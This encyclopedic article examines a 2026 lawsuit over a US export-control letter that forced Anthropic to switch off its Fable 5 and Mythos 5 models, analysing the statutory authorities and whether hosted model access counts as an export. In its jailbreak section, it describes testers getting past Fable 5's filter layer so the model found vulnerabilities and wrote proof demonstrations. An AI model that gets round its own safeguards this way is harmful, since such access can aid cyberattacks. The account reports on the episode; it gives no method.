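# Legion LegalTech v. United States: the lawsuit over the export order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

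## The company, the two models and the eleven days before the lawsuit

*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States* was a lawsuit over the US government's power to decide who may use a commercial AI model. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, filed it on 23 June 2026 in the federal district court in Washington, DC. Eleven days earlier, the Commerce Department had sent a letter to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the letter was the first known use of US export controls on national security grounds against a particular frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its day). The department withdrew the letter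 a week after Legion sued. Legion then dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane.

Export controls let a government require a seller to get permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), Congress gave the Commerce Department this power over civilian items with possible military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which define an export and specify when an exporter needs a licence. Under ECRA, anyone who wilfully violates the regulations, or an order or licence issued under the act, commits a crime, as the Justice Department noted in a filing in another case.

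BIS can require one company to get a licence for a particular export by writing to it privately, without issuing a general rule. Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. The department has sent them fairly regularly to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to the legal journal Just Security. The June 12 letter was one of these, but it concerned "foreign persons" in general. Under the EAR, a foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or an entity not organised under US law. A Canadian engineer is therefore a foreign person whether in Toronto or in San Francisco on a temporary work visa.

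Unlike chip buyers, Anthropic's customers receive no object. A working model consists of its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and the architecture that uses them. Customers receive neither. Under an arrangement called hosted access, they send prompts over the internet to servers where the weights stay, and the servers send back answers. Much of the legal argument depended on the fact that customers never receive the model, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes its title from the question this raises.

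### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic launched the two models on 9 June. They shared one underlying model but differed in who could use them and with what restrictions, as Thubron explains in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government* (TechSpot). Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders, infrastructure providers and selected researchers. It sold Fable 5 to the public with heavy safeguards. These blocked or diverted risky requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, sometimes by switching the user to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

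About two months before, Anthropic had built a model called Claude Mythos Preview and judged it too dangerous to release publicly. Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable* puts Fable 5 in the same class, and Anthropic advertised it as a version of Mythos with elaborate safeguards. A user who got past all of those safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5, which is why a report of a jailbreak (a way to get a model to give help its safeguards are meant to refuse) could alarm the government so much.

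The fullest description of how well the safeguards worked comes from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), a defence of its own product that the company published on the evening of the shutdown. Anthropic wrote that in the weeks before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, several private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. It said none of them had found a universal jailbreak, one that would open up a wide range of cyber capabilities at once. Anthropic expected that people would probably find universal jailbreaks in time, and it said that every safeguard in the industry was open to narrower ones.

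Anthropic planned to limit what narrow jailbreaks could yield, make universal ones very hard to find, and monitor usage closely enough to shut down attacks that succeeded. To do this, it required Fable customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it admitted hurt its relations with customers. Many users had also complained that the safeguards blocked too much. Federal testers had worked on Fable 5 before the launch, and the letter came three days after the launch.

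### From the letter to the lawsuit

Anthropic received the letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model, and before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere in the world, including its own employees. Anthropic wrote that evening that it understood the Commerce Department's national security concern to be a jailbreak of Fable 5, but that the department had given no specifics.

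BIS gave Anthropic about ninety minutes to comply or face civil and criminal penalties, according to Legion's complaint as reported in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. That would put the deadline a little before 7 pm. Legion did not receive the letter, and Anthropic's statement gives the time it arrived but no deadline, so the ninety minutes is best treated as an allegation. The shutdown was certainly fast, since Fortune (2026) was reporting it by 12:25 am the next day.

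The licence requirement covered only foreign persons, so in principle Anthropic could have kept serving Americans. But according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since the requirement also covered foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers. By its own account, it was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, kept running. The UK's AI Security Institute also lost access to the two models, which it was still evaluating.

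Mayer Brown reads the department's letter as imposing a licence requirement, which Anthropic met by shutting the models down for everyone. Press accounts often don't separate the letter from the shutdown. The Next Web writes that the department required Anthropic to disable the models for foreign nationals, and MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the company was told to "disband" them. The distinction matters to a customer suing the government, because the government can respond that the shutdown was Anthropic's choice. Legion's lawyers evidently anticipated this argument. "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access," they wrote in the complaint, adding that the company had obeyed a government command under threat of enforcement.

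For the first few days, outsiders had to guess at the legal basis because the government had not published the letter. Just Security's analysis, written during those days, said only that ECRA was the most likely source of authority. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, so Legion had the text before it sued. Three days later, Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) described the letter as an unprecedented use of export law that stretched rules about transferring technology to cover using it. It also reported that developers and their customers were concerned about where the government might intervene next.

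Both models were still offline when Legion sued on 23 June. Thubron reports that Anthropic had already restored Fable 5 with nationality checks and extra screening, and that the checks still shut out part of Legion's development team. That cannot be right, because The Next Web reported the day after the filing that both models remained offline, and the government did not withdraw the letter until the following week. Thubron's version would change the case, because only Legion's Canadian staff would still have lacked access to Fable 5.

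### Legion and its software

Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, is a lawyer who graduated from Santa Clara University's law school in 2016. He launched the company through the university's start-up programme, the Bronco Ventures Accelerator, according to Santa Clara Law's *From Law School to Legion, Arthur Rothrock J.D. '16 brings Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The directory Legaltech Hub lists the company as founded in 2024, with law firms of 20 to 99 lawyers as its target customers.

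Legion's product drafts court papers for California litigators. A lawyer uploads the documents of a case and approves a strategic outline, and the software then generates a complete, formatted draft, which the lawyer can revise by typing instructions in plain English. In a January 2026 release, Legion described this process for complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, and said it cut the work from days to minutes. The software exports the finished draft, ready to file, as a Word file or as a PDF with exhibits attached. The platform also covered discovery, when each side demands evidence from the other. In March 2026, the company added a tool for motions, oppositions, replies, mediation briefs and urgent applications to a judge. Legion said in a release that month that users had reported cutting staffing costs by up to 27%.

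Legion depended on Anthropic's models for its platform. It told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, which it called integral to building and operating the product. TechRadar reported only that Legion was integrating Fable 5 into its drafting and case-management tools. That account fits the timing better, because Fable 5 had been available for a little over three days and Legion had been selling its software for months before that. Still, a company can quickly come to rely on a new model when its engineers use it to write the software as well as to run it, and Legion described Fable 5 as the latest tool at the centre of its development.

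Some of those engineers were Canadian nationals working from Canada. They were foreign persons under the EAR and outside the United States, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to serve them even if it had found a way to restore access for Americans. Perhaps because of them, Mealey's *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored* (2026) calls Legion itself a Canadian startup. The other evidence points to California. Legion's March release has a San Jose dateline, Legaltech Hub lists a US headquarters and only US offices, and The Next Web describes an American company with Canadians on its development team. If Legion had been organised under Canadian law, it would itself have been a foreign person, and the letter would have barred Anthropic from serving it at all without a licence. Legion was instead an American customer that lost access because of a measure aimed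 at foreigners.

### What Legion asked the court to do

Legion sued the United States in the US District Court for the District of Columbia (No. 1:26-cv-02225). Nick Solosky, Greg Ewing and Diana Shutzer of Spencer Fane represented the company. Shutzer's practice includes export controls and government contracts. Legion alleged that the government had exceeded its authority under three statutes.

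One was ECRA, the export-control statute. Legion argued that access to a cloud-hosted model fits none of the numbered categories on BIS's list of controlled items. It also disputed that letting a person use a model over the internet counts as a "release", the EAR's term for making controlled technology or source code known to a foreign person.

Legion also invoked the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the statute behind most US sanctions, although the department's letter had cited ECRA. Unlike ECRA, IEEPA bars the President from using it to restrict "informational materials", and Legion argued in five paragraphs of its complaint that this protection applied.

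The remaining claim rested on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the law courts usually apply when they review federal agencies' actions and set aside those that are unlawful or unreasoned. Legion accepted that the government had acted out of concern about a jailbreak that let users get the models to review code and find vulnerabilities. But it argued that all frontier models can do this and that singling out Anthropic's made little sense.

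Legion wanted the court to vacate (cancel) the directive and to issue a preliminary injunction, which would bar the government from enforcing it while the case went on. Accounts differ on whether Legion had already asked for the injunction. MLex lists it among the things Legion was seeking, while The Next Web and Thubron write that Legion planned to seek it. Mealey's describes the aim as restoring Legion's access, but an order against the government could only remove the legal obstacle. Anthropic was not a party to the case and would still have had to turn the models back on.

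Anthropic chose to negotiate over the export letter instead of suing, and a small customer brought the challenge. The company said it was "grateful to the administration" for working with it towards a quick resolution. A spokesperson added that it remained committed to working with the government to protect critical infrastructure and keep the US ahead in AI, Business Today (2026) reports. Anthropic had been more critical on the night of the shutdown, when it called the episode a misunderstanding but also wrote that the government had not met the standards of a transparent, fair and clear process. It was already suing the administration in Washington and California over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, which came after it refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Rothrock asked what would stop the government from doing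 the same to another company, such as OpenAI. The Commerce Department and the White House did not respond to reporters' requests for comment.

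## What the June 12 letter ordered and on what grounds

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick addressed the brief letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Most of its legal effect came from one sentence, which *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times, quotes in full. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the two models. The requirement applied to "any destination worldwide" and to "any 'foreign person' wherever located".

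An individually validated licence is permission that BIS gives one applicant for the transactions described in its application. For many American goods, sellers can rely on standing exceptions instead. Heal Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic would have had to apply through BIS's online portal and mention the letter on the form. Under one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, BIS officials start from a presumption of refusal. Fable 5 had so many users that Anthropic could hardly have kept its foreign customers by applying for licences, and for those customers the requirement amounted to a ban.

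Heal Security lists four kinds of transfer that the letter covered:

- sending or taking a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States, which is a deemed export

These four terms fit physical goods or files better than a hosted service, whose customers receive neither. Lawyers disagreed about whether hosted access fits any of them.

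The letter's phrases "any destination" and "any foreign person" set separate tests, and meeting either one was enough. A Canadian engineer in San Francisco was covered as a foreign person. Under Commerce's theory that access is an export, Anthropic would also have needed a licence to serve an American citizen working in Paris, because Paris was a foreign destination. Press summaries that described a ban on foreigners left out Americans abroad.

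Most of those summaries, and Anthropic's own statement, also used the phrase "foreign national", but Lutnick wrote "foreign person", which under the EAR excludes lawful permanent residents. An Indian citizen with a green card who worked at Anthropic could therefore have kept full access to the models, while a colleague on a temporary work visa lost it. The distinction made no difference to customers, who had all lost access.

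Lutnick warned that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to the letter as quoted in Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. Gizmodo also reported the ninety-minute deadline. Its report came five days into the shutdown and nearly a week before Legion alleged the deadline, so the figure did not originate with Legion's lawyers. The requirement would last until BIS revised or rescinded it in another letter.

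In the June 12 letter, Lutnick repeated the legal standard from the regulation he was using, an "unacceptable risk" that the models would reach foreign military intelligence, but he offered no facts to show that the standard was met. Harvard Law Review notes that he did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Press accounts therefore seem to conflict on whether he gave a reason, though both versions are fair. News Times reports that he gave no basis for the restrictions, while *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald by a reporter who had seen the letter, gives the reason in its headline.

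### How an "is informed" letter works

An exporter normally works out for itself whether it needs a licence by checking BIS's list of controlled items and asking whether it knows of a forbidden use or user. Once BIS sends a company an "is informed" letter saying that a certain export carries too much risk, the company needs a licence whatever it knows or believes about its customer. The requirement takes effect at once, and BIS doesn't have to propose a rule and collect public comments first, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

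BIS had previously sent such letters to chip companies. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, its letters to makers of semiconductors and chip-making equipment typically concerned particular buyers that might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and often came before a broader public rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that Nvidia received one in 2025 about exports of certain products to China. In each case the exporter could stop the affected sales and continue the rest of its business. Like the chip letters, Lutnick's letter named a company and particular products, in this case two, but it applied worldwide rather than to a Chinese buyer or a single country.

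Commerce can also send such letters without the agreement of other departments. Officials from State, Defense and Energy review export licence applications alongside Commerce. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that "is informed" letters don't necessarily get the same review, and that the Anthropic controls had no interagency review because the law did not require one. S&P Global (2026) reported his testimony on 17 July. Skipping the review saves time when a shipment is about to leave port, but it also lets one department make a large policy decision alone. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained at the same hearing that private letters were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

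### The emerging-technology power in section 4817

Lutnick relied first on 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of ECRA. Press reports summarised it as a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, but the section also sets out steps whose order matters.

The President must first set up and lead a regular process in which Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies only if it is essential to national security and falls outside certain categories that the law already treats as critical. The agencies must draw on public and classified information, information from government reviews of foreign investments, and BIS's advisory committees. They must consider how far other countries have developed the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and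 how well they would limit its spread abroad. The process must also include a notice and comment period in which companies and researchers can object.

Subsection (b) directs the Commerce Secretary to control "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". He may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", or publish regulations.

That passage about informing a person is the government's strongest textual support. Congress plainly had private letters in mind and approved of them. A government lawyer could add that interim controls exist for speed, and that a months-long comment period would give foreign militaries the access the control was meant to prevent. The act's statement of policy in the U.S. Code also calls for regulating the release of emerging technologies to foreign persons "as warranted regardless of the nature of the underlying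 transaction". A model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software is a strong candidate for a new technology essential to national security.

But the interim power covers only technology that the agencies have already identified. The power is still useful on that reading, because Commerce needs time after the identification to draft a regulation with technical thresholds, exceptions and country rules, and a letter can control the technology in the meantime. On the government's reading, the Secretary could identify a technology and control it in the same private letter, and the comment period would protect nobody. Lawyers read the section as a two-step process long before this dispute. Akin Gump's *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls* (2018), written a month after the act became law, describes an "interagency, regular order process" for identifying technologies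 and adding controls. The statement of policy that supports the government's argument on breadth weakens its argument here, because it also calls for identification efforts that draw on expertise from across government, industry and academia.

Kessler's testimony does not establish whether anyone had identified frontier models before the letter was sent. He was comparing "is informed" letters, which need no sign-off from the Defense Department, with licence applications, which other departments review one by one. The section 4817 process is separate and decides whether Commerce may use the section for a technology at all.

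The closest precedent the government might cite is the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put model weights under export control. The rule would be awkward to cite because it covered weights, which Anthropic's customers never receive, and because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, saying it stifled innovation. Chris McGuire said on ChinaTalk that the administration was still declining to enforce those controls on models while introducing new ones of its own.

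Even for a properly identified technology, the Secretary must take into account which countries already face restrictions, and the likely end uses and end users, when he sets the level of control. A single rule for Canada and North Korea shows little sign of that, although "take into account" is a weak requirement and a court might accept very little as enough. Congress also told Commerce that it need not require licences when an American company sells a finished product that it generally makes available to customers. Commerce may still require them, but the provision suggests that ordinary commercial sales were not Congress's main concern. The section does not reach anything that IEEPA's exemptions protect, including informational materials, so Legion could invoke that protection without showing that the government had used IEEPA.

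An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before. Heal Security says only that Commerce had never used it against a commercially available AI model. Either way, Commerce had no settled practice to cite in defense of the letter, and on the text alone the missing identification looks like a serious defect.

### The military-intelligence rule in section 744.22

The other authority, section 744.22(b) of the EAR, requires no identification process. It also applies to any item subject to the EAR, whether or not it is on BIS's control list. This greatly weakens Legion's argument that access to a hosted model fits none of the list's numbered categories. Legion could still reply that access to a model is not an item, or that answering a prompt does not transfer one.

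The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created these controls in a January 2021 interim rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls*. The current text, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence for "specific exports, reexports, or transfers" if BIS sees an unacceptable risk that the item will go, directly or by diversion, to a military-intelligence end use in certain countries or to those countries' military-intelligence end users.

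The regulation names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds the countries in two of BIS's embargo groups. Its examples include bodies from Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria.

A military-intelligence end user is an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of a country's armed forces or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. A different section covers civilian spy agencies. A military-intelligence end use covers only developing, producing, operating or maintaining certain military items in support of such an organisation. The government would probably have a stronger argument if it relied on the end user rather than the end use, because it would not have to link Fable 5 to any particular weapon.

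Canada is not on the country list. For unlisted countries, the regulation covers only the end users it names, and none of them is Canadian. BIS could therefore send a letter about Canadian software developers only if it thought the model might reach someone else through them.

The government's argument has to be about that route, and it is a respectable one. The regulation covers diversion, so the customer need not be in a listed country, and goods often reach embargoed armies through buyers in friendly countries. Access to a model is easier to pass on than a chip. Somebody can open an account in Toronto and give the password to a person in Moscow, or forward the answers. The regulation also covers the listed countries' intelligence officers "wherever located", and Anthropic had no reliable way of telling who its users were. On these facts, BIS might conclude that any narrower restriction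 would let access through. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, makes a broader case for the government, that export controls have always reached intangible software and technology and that a frontier model is the sort of dual-use capability they are meant to govern.

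This argument does not account for the word "specific". A licence requirement that covers every foreign person does not identify any exports as riskier than others. To justify it under this section, BIS would need to find an unacceptable risk of diversion from Legion's engineers, Anthropic's foreign staff and the UK's AI Security Institute. The same reasoning would also apply to Americans in the United States, whom the letter did not restrict, because they can share a password or forward an answer as easily as a Canadian can. And if the mere possibility of diversion is enough, BIS could use a rule about the military-intelligence services of ten or so countries to require a licence for any capable software product everywhere.

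The order's worldwide reach seems to have been deliberate. Gizmodo reports that President Trump refused British Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt the UK. Mayer Brown, despite its concessions on the facts, calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the letter was so badly drafted that it might not restrict chatbot access at all. He argues that export laws "are not a roving license to ban unsafe products" and that an administration that fears dangerous models should go to Congress.

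Section 744.22 could probably have supported a narrower letter, one covering the listed countries and any customers elsewhere whom BIS had some reason to suspect, provided that hosted access counts as an export. Citing section 4817 as well does not obviously justify a broader one. That section has no country list, but it applies only to technology that agencies have identified, and nobody has pointed to an identification of the technology Lutnick wanted to control. Neither provision by itself authorizes the worldwide control he wanted.

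Rozenshtein, who is no defender of the administration's earlier moves against Anthropic, called the legal framework "at least facially plausible". But he was writing on 15 June, before Bloomberg published the letter, and was judging the export regulations in general. He thought that a ban on all foreign access would need a justification based on the weakness of Anthropic's safeguards, and that the two sides disagreed on this point.

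### The jailbreak

Lutnick's letter mentioned neither a jailbreak nor cybersecurity. Everything known about those issues comes from press reports, Anthropic and people who publicly sided with the government.

Reports trace the letter to Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also runs Anthropic's models on its cloud. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks, and that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the finding on to officials. Gizmodo names Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among those who heard about it.

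David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, gave the fullest version of the government's case, which Rozenshtein quotes. Sacks wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials turned to export controls reluctantly, because the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

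Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its statement on the night of the shutdown. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. It had also read a report that it believed was the basis for the letter, and said it had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things without any bypass. It said nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to a harmful result.

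These accounts differ first on how serious the finding was. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*, Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at an AI security start-up, described it in more detail than either side. Fable 5 had two layers of protection. Anthropic had trained the model to refuse offensive cyber work, and a simpler filter in front of it blocked requests that looked malicious. Amazon's testers got past the filter and could then get the model to find individual flaws and write small demonstrations that the flaws were real. They did not claim to have obtained Mythos 5's unusual ability to work through an enormous codebase for hours and then produce complete, working attacks.

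Stamos organised a campaign against the letter, so he is not neutral, but his account is useful because it partly supports both sides. If he is right, Anthropic's description of a request to read code and fix it was a little too mild, since demonstrating a flaw is a step towards an attack. Sacks's term "cyber weapon" would be less accurate still. Stamos thought Anthropic had partly brought the trouble on itself by advertising Mythos as far beyond every other model. He also pointed out that Opus 4.8, which Anthropic kept selling throughout, would carry out without refusal the same request Amazon had made of Fable 5.

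Anthropic's defenders tended to overlook a reply to the point about other models. Only safeguards separated Fable 5's users from something close to Mythos 5, so an official could accept that Amazon's results were unremarkable and still worry that somebody who had beaten one layer of protection three days after launch would beat the rest within a month. GPT-5.5 poses no such risk if there is nothing stronger behind its refusals. Pre-launch testers' failure to find a universal jailbreak counts against this worry, but Anthropic itself expected that people would eventually find one. The two sides therefore disagreed as much about how much protection is enough as about what Amazon had found, and the government had published no standard for sufficient protection.

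Sacks's claim that Anthropic refused to act is harder to check because no published account gives a date for the request. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved Fable 5 for release after the pre-launch tests, and that the administration first contacted Anthropic about the problem on Friday 12 June, the day of the letter. If that is right, the request, the refusal and the decision to use export controls all happened within one day, and Anthropic had very little time to fix anything. Sacks's description of a last resort would be more believable if officials had raised the matter earlier in the week.

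Other explanations circulated. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*, some people believed that Anthropic had angered the White House by sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecommunications company without permission. Others saw the letter as a continuation of the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged that suspicion when he welcomed the letter as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. Reports that the government had no plans to control other models with similar abilities added to the suspicion, and the digital-rights group EFF also criticised this inconsistency. None of this proves a motive, and an administration can both dislike a company and have a real security concern about its product.

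The jailbreak is at least compatible with the letter's stated ground, since a jailbroken Fable 5 would be useful to the GRU. It would be just as useful to a criminal gang in Ohio, but the letter did not address use by people in the United States who were not foreign persons. Export law gives Commerce no general power to recall an unsafe product, so officials had to express their main fear, whatever it was, as a risk that foreigners would obtain something. Section 744.22 allowed them to do so by private notice. How closely a court could have compared the stated ground with the real one depends on how far courts may review export decisions at all.

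### The experts' letter and the twelve questions

On 14 June, two days after the shutdown, a group led by Stamos published an open letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to lift the restrictions. Reuters counted more than 80 signatories the next day, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, and SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reported more than 100. The signatories called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They argued that the jailbreak had only enabled secure code review, which they did not consider an offensive capability, and that GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models and the Chinese open-source model Kimi could do similar work. They also argued that the shutdown had deprived defenders of a good tool while attackers could still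 use any they liked.

Many of the signatories use competing models for security work every day, so their comparison carries weight, but they were less well placed to judge what the government knew. Stamos told Hendrix that there was "no evidence" that Amazon had got anything from Fable 5 that other models would not provide, though as an outsider he was describing only what had become public. His point about procedure was stronger. When aviation regulators ground a Boeing aircraft, he said, Boeing knows which rule it has broken and what it must do to fly again. The letter Anthropic received included a licensing procedure but did not list what the company had to fix.

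On 18 June, Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, raised the same complaint in a letter to Lutnick. The letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), which Liccardo's office published, contains twelve questions. They asked for a response by 26 June.

Several of the questions concern the order's legal weaknesses. The members asked Lutnick to name every authority he relied on, and to say whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public-notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. (The notice requirement is real, but it is in subsection (a) of section 4817, not the paragraph they cited.) They asked for the facts behind the finding of a military-intelligence risk, the technical evaluations, and the names of those who carried them out.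 They also asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard.

The members asked when the government first told Anthropic of its concern, and whether it asked the company to pause or repair the model voluntarily before sending the letter. Answers to those two questions might have settled the argument over Sacks's account. The members also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the requirement lifted or a licence granted, who would decide, and whether other developers had received such letters or should expect them. They offered to hear the answers in a classified session, so secrecy alone was not a good reason to withhold them.

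Commerce does not appear to have published a reply. On the day of the deadline, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter exempting certain users of Mythos 5 after an evaluation of "diversion risks." Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) mentions the evaluation but gives no further detail.

Kessler came closest to an answer when he testified in July. When Representative Pramila Jayapal asked him about the reported call from Jassy, he would neither confirm nor deny it. He said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on officials' own evaluation of the dangers of letting the model spread. Asked if BIS had done that evaluation, he said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department. He did not say what the evaluation had found or whether anyone had run it on another company's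 model. He told the committee that AI developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they failed to bring new models to the government voluntarily.

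## Whether using a model over the internet is an export

Both powers that Lutnick cited apply only to exports and related transfers, and neither lets the government require a licence merely to use a computer program. If answering a foreign customer's prompt is not an export, Commerce could not have required a licence for that customer, even with strong evidence about the jailbreak. Legion made this argument in its complaint, and Mayer Brown called the idea that access to a model is an export "novel".

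### What the regulations count as an export

The definitions are in part 734 of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Under section 734.13, an export is an "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which includes sending or taking an item out of the country "in any manner". Shipping a crate and emailing a file abroad both count, regardless of the recipient's nationality.

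A deemed export happens when someone releases or otherwise transfers technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats it as an export to the country where that person most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Source code is a program as programmers write it, and object code is the compiled version that a computer runs. BIS expressly excluded object code from the deemed-export rule.

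Under section 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges them with a foreign person in speech or writing. A foreign engineer who sees a machine therefore receives technology under the EAR only if she learns from it how to build or run one.

"Technology" has a narrower meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. Rozenshtein quotes the regulations as covering "information necessary" for the development or use of a covered item. Mayer Brown says the statute uses "necessary" but the regulations use "required". Under either wording, information that is merely helpful isn't technology, so the EAR doesn't cover it. That excludes most of what a chatbot writes, such as a motion to compel discovery. Mayer Brown points out that the EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been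 there since at least 1996, so BIS almost certainly didn't have chatbots in mind.

The government gains little by showing that Fable 5 is an item "subject to the EAR", because nearly everything in the United States is, including the weights on a server in Virginia. The phrase sets the outer limit of BIS's jurisdiction. An exporter needs a licence only when another provision requires one for a particular transaction.

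BIS can also define an export without requiring delivery, as it has for spacecraft. It counts certain transfers of a spacecraft's registration, control or ownership as exports even if the spacecraft stays where it is. It has written no similar rule for software that customers use remotely.

### The weights, the answers and the running model

Rozenshtein distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control: the weights, the content the model produces, and any access to the running model.

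Export law applies most easily to a model's weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model, so handing them over is much like handing over a machine. BIS treated them this way in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which created a control-list category, 4E091, for the weights of advanced models. In the rule, BIS also claimed jurisdiction over weights produced abroad in facilities equipped with controlled chips, whatever their destination, and over fine-tuned or compressed copies.

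Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, but the provision on foreign-produced weights still appeared in the EAR in April 2026. Commerce might therefore have argued that weights were still formally controlled. That would not have helped it against Legion, because the rule did not address whether a model as a whole is technology, and the weights stayed with Anthropic.

The model's answers leave Anthropic's servers every time somebody uses it. An answer that crosses the border is plainly a transmission out of the United States, and the remaining question is whether it contains anything the EAR cover.

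Someone who uses a model over the internet receives its answers but no part of the model itself. To require a licence for all foreign use, Commerce had to argue either that using a model amounts to receiving it, or that some answers are dangerous enough to justify blocking all of them.

### Five users

Suppose a Legion developer in Canada asks Fable 5 for a function that sorts exhibits by date, and a server in the United States returns the code. The code is software, and Anthropic has transmitted it out of the country, so the EAR apply to it. But ordinary business software needs no licence for Canada. The June 12 letter required a licence to export Fable 5, not the code it writes, and no part of Fable 5 went to Canada. Under the text of the regulations, the developer could use the model freely.

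Suppose a French lawyer visiting New York sends the same prompt from her hotel. Nothing leaves the country, so Commerce could rely only on the deemed-export rule, which requires a release or other transfer of technology or source code. The forty lines of code she receives are not controlled, and she learns nothing about Fable 5's weights, architecture or source code, so the regulations do not cover her use of the model either.

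An American citizen working in Toronto is not a foreign person, so nobody can make a deemed export to him. BIS exempts transfers of software and technology between Americans inside the United States, and between Americans inside one foreign country, but not from the United States to an American abroad. Emailing him the weights would therefore be an export. If he only sends prompts, he is in the same position as Legion's developer. Commerce could not point to anything revealed to a foreigner in his case, so it had to argue that sending an answer to Toronto also sends the model there.

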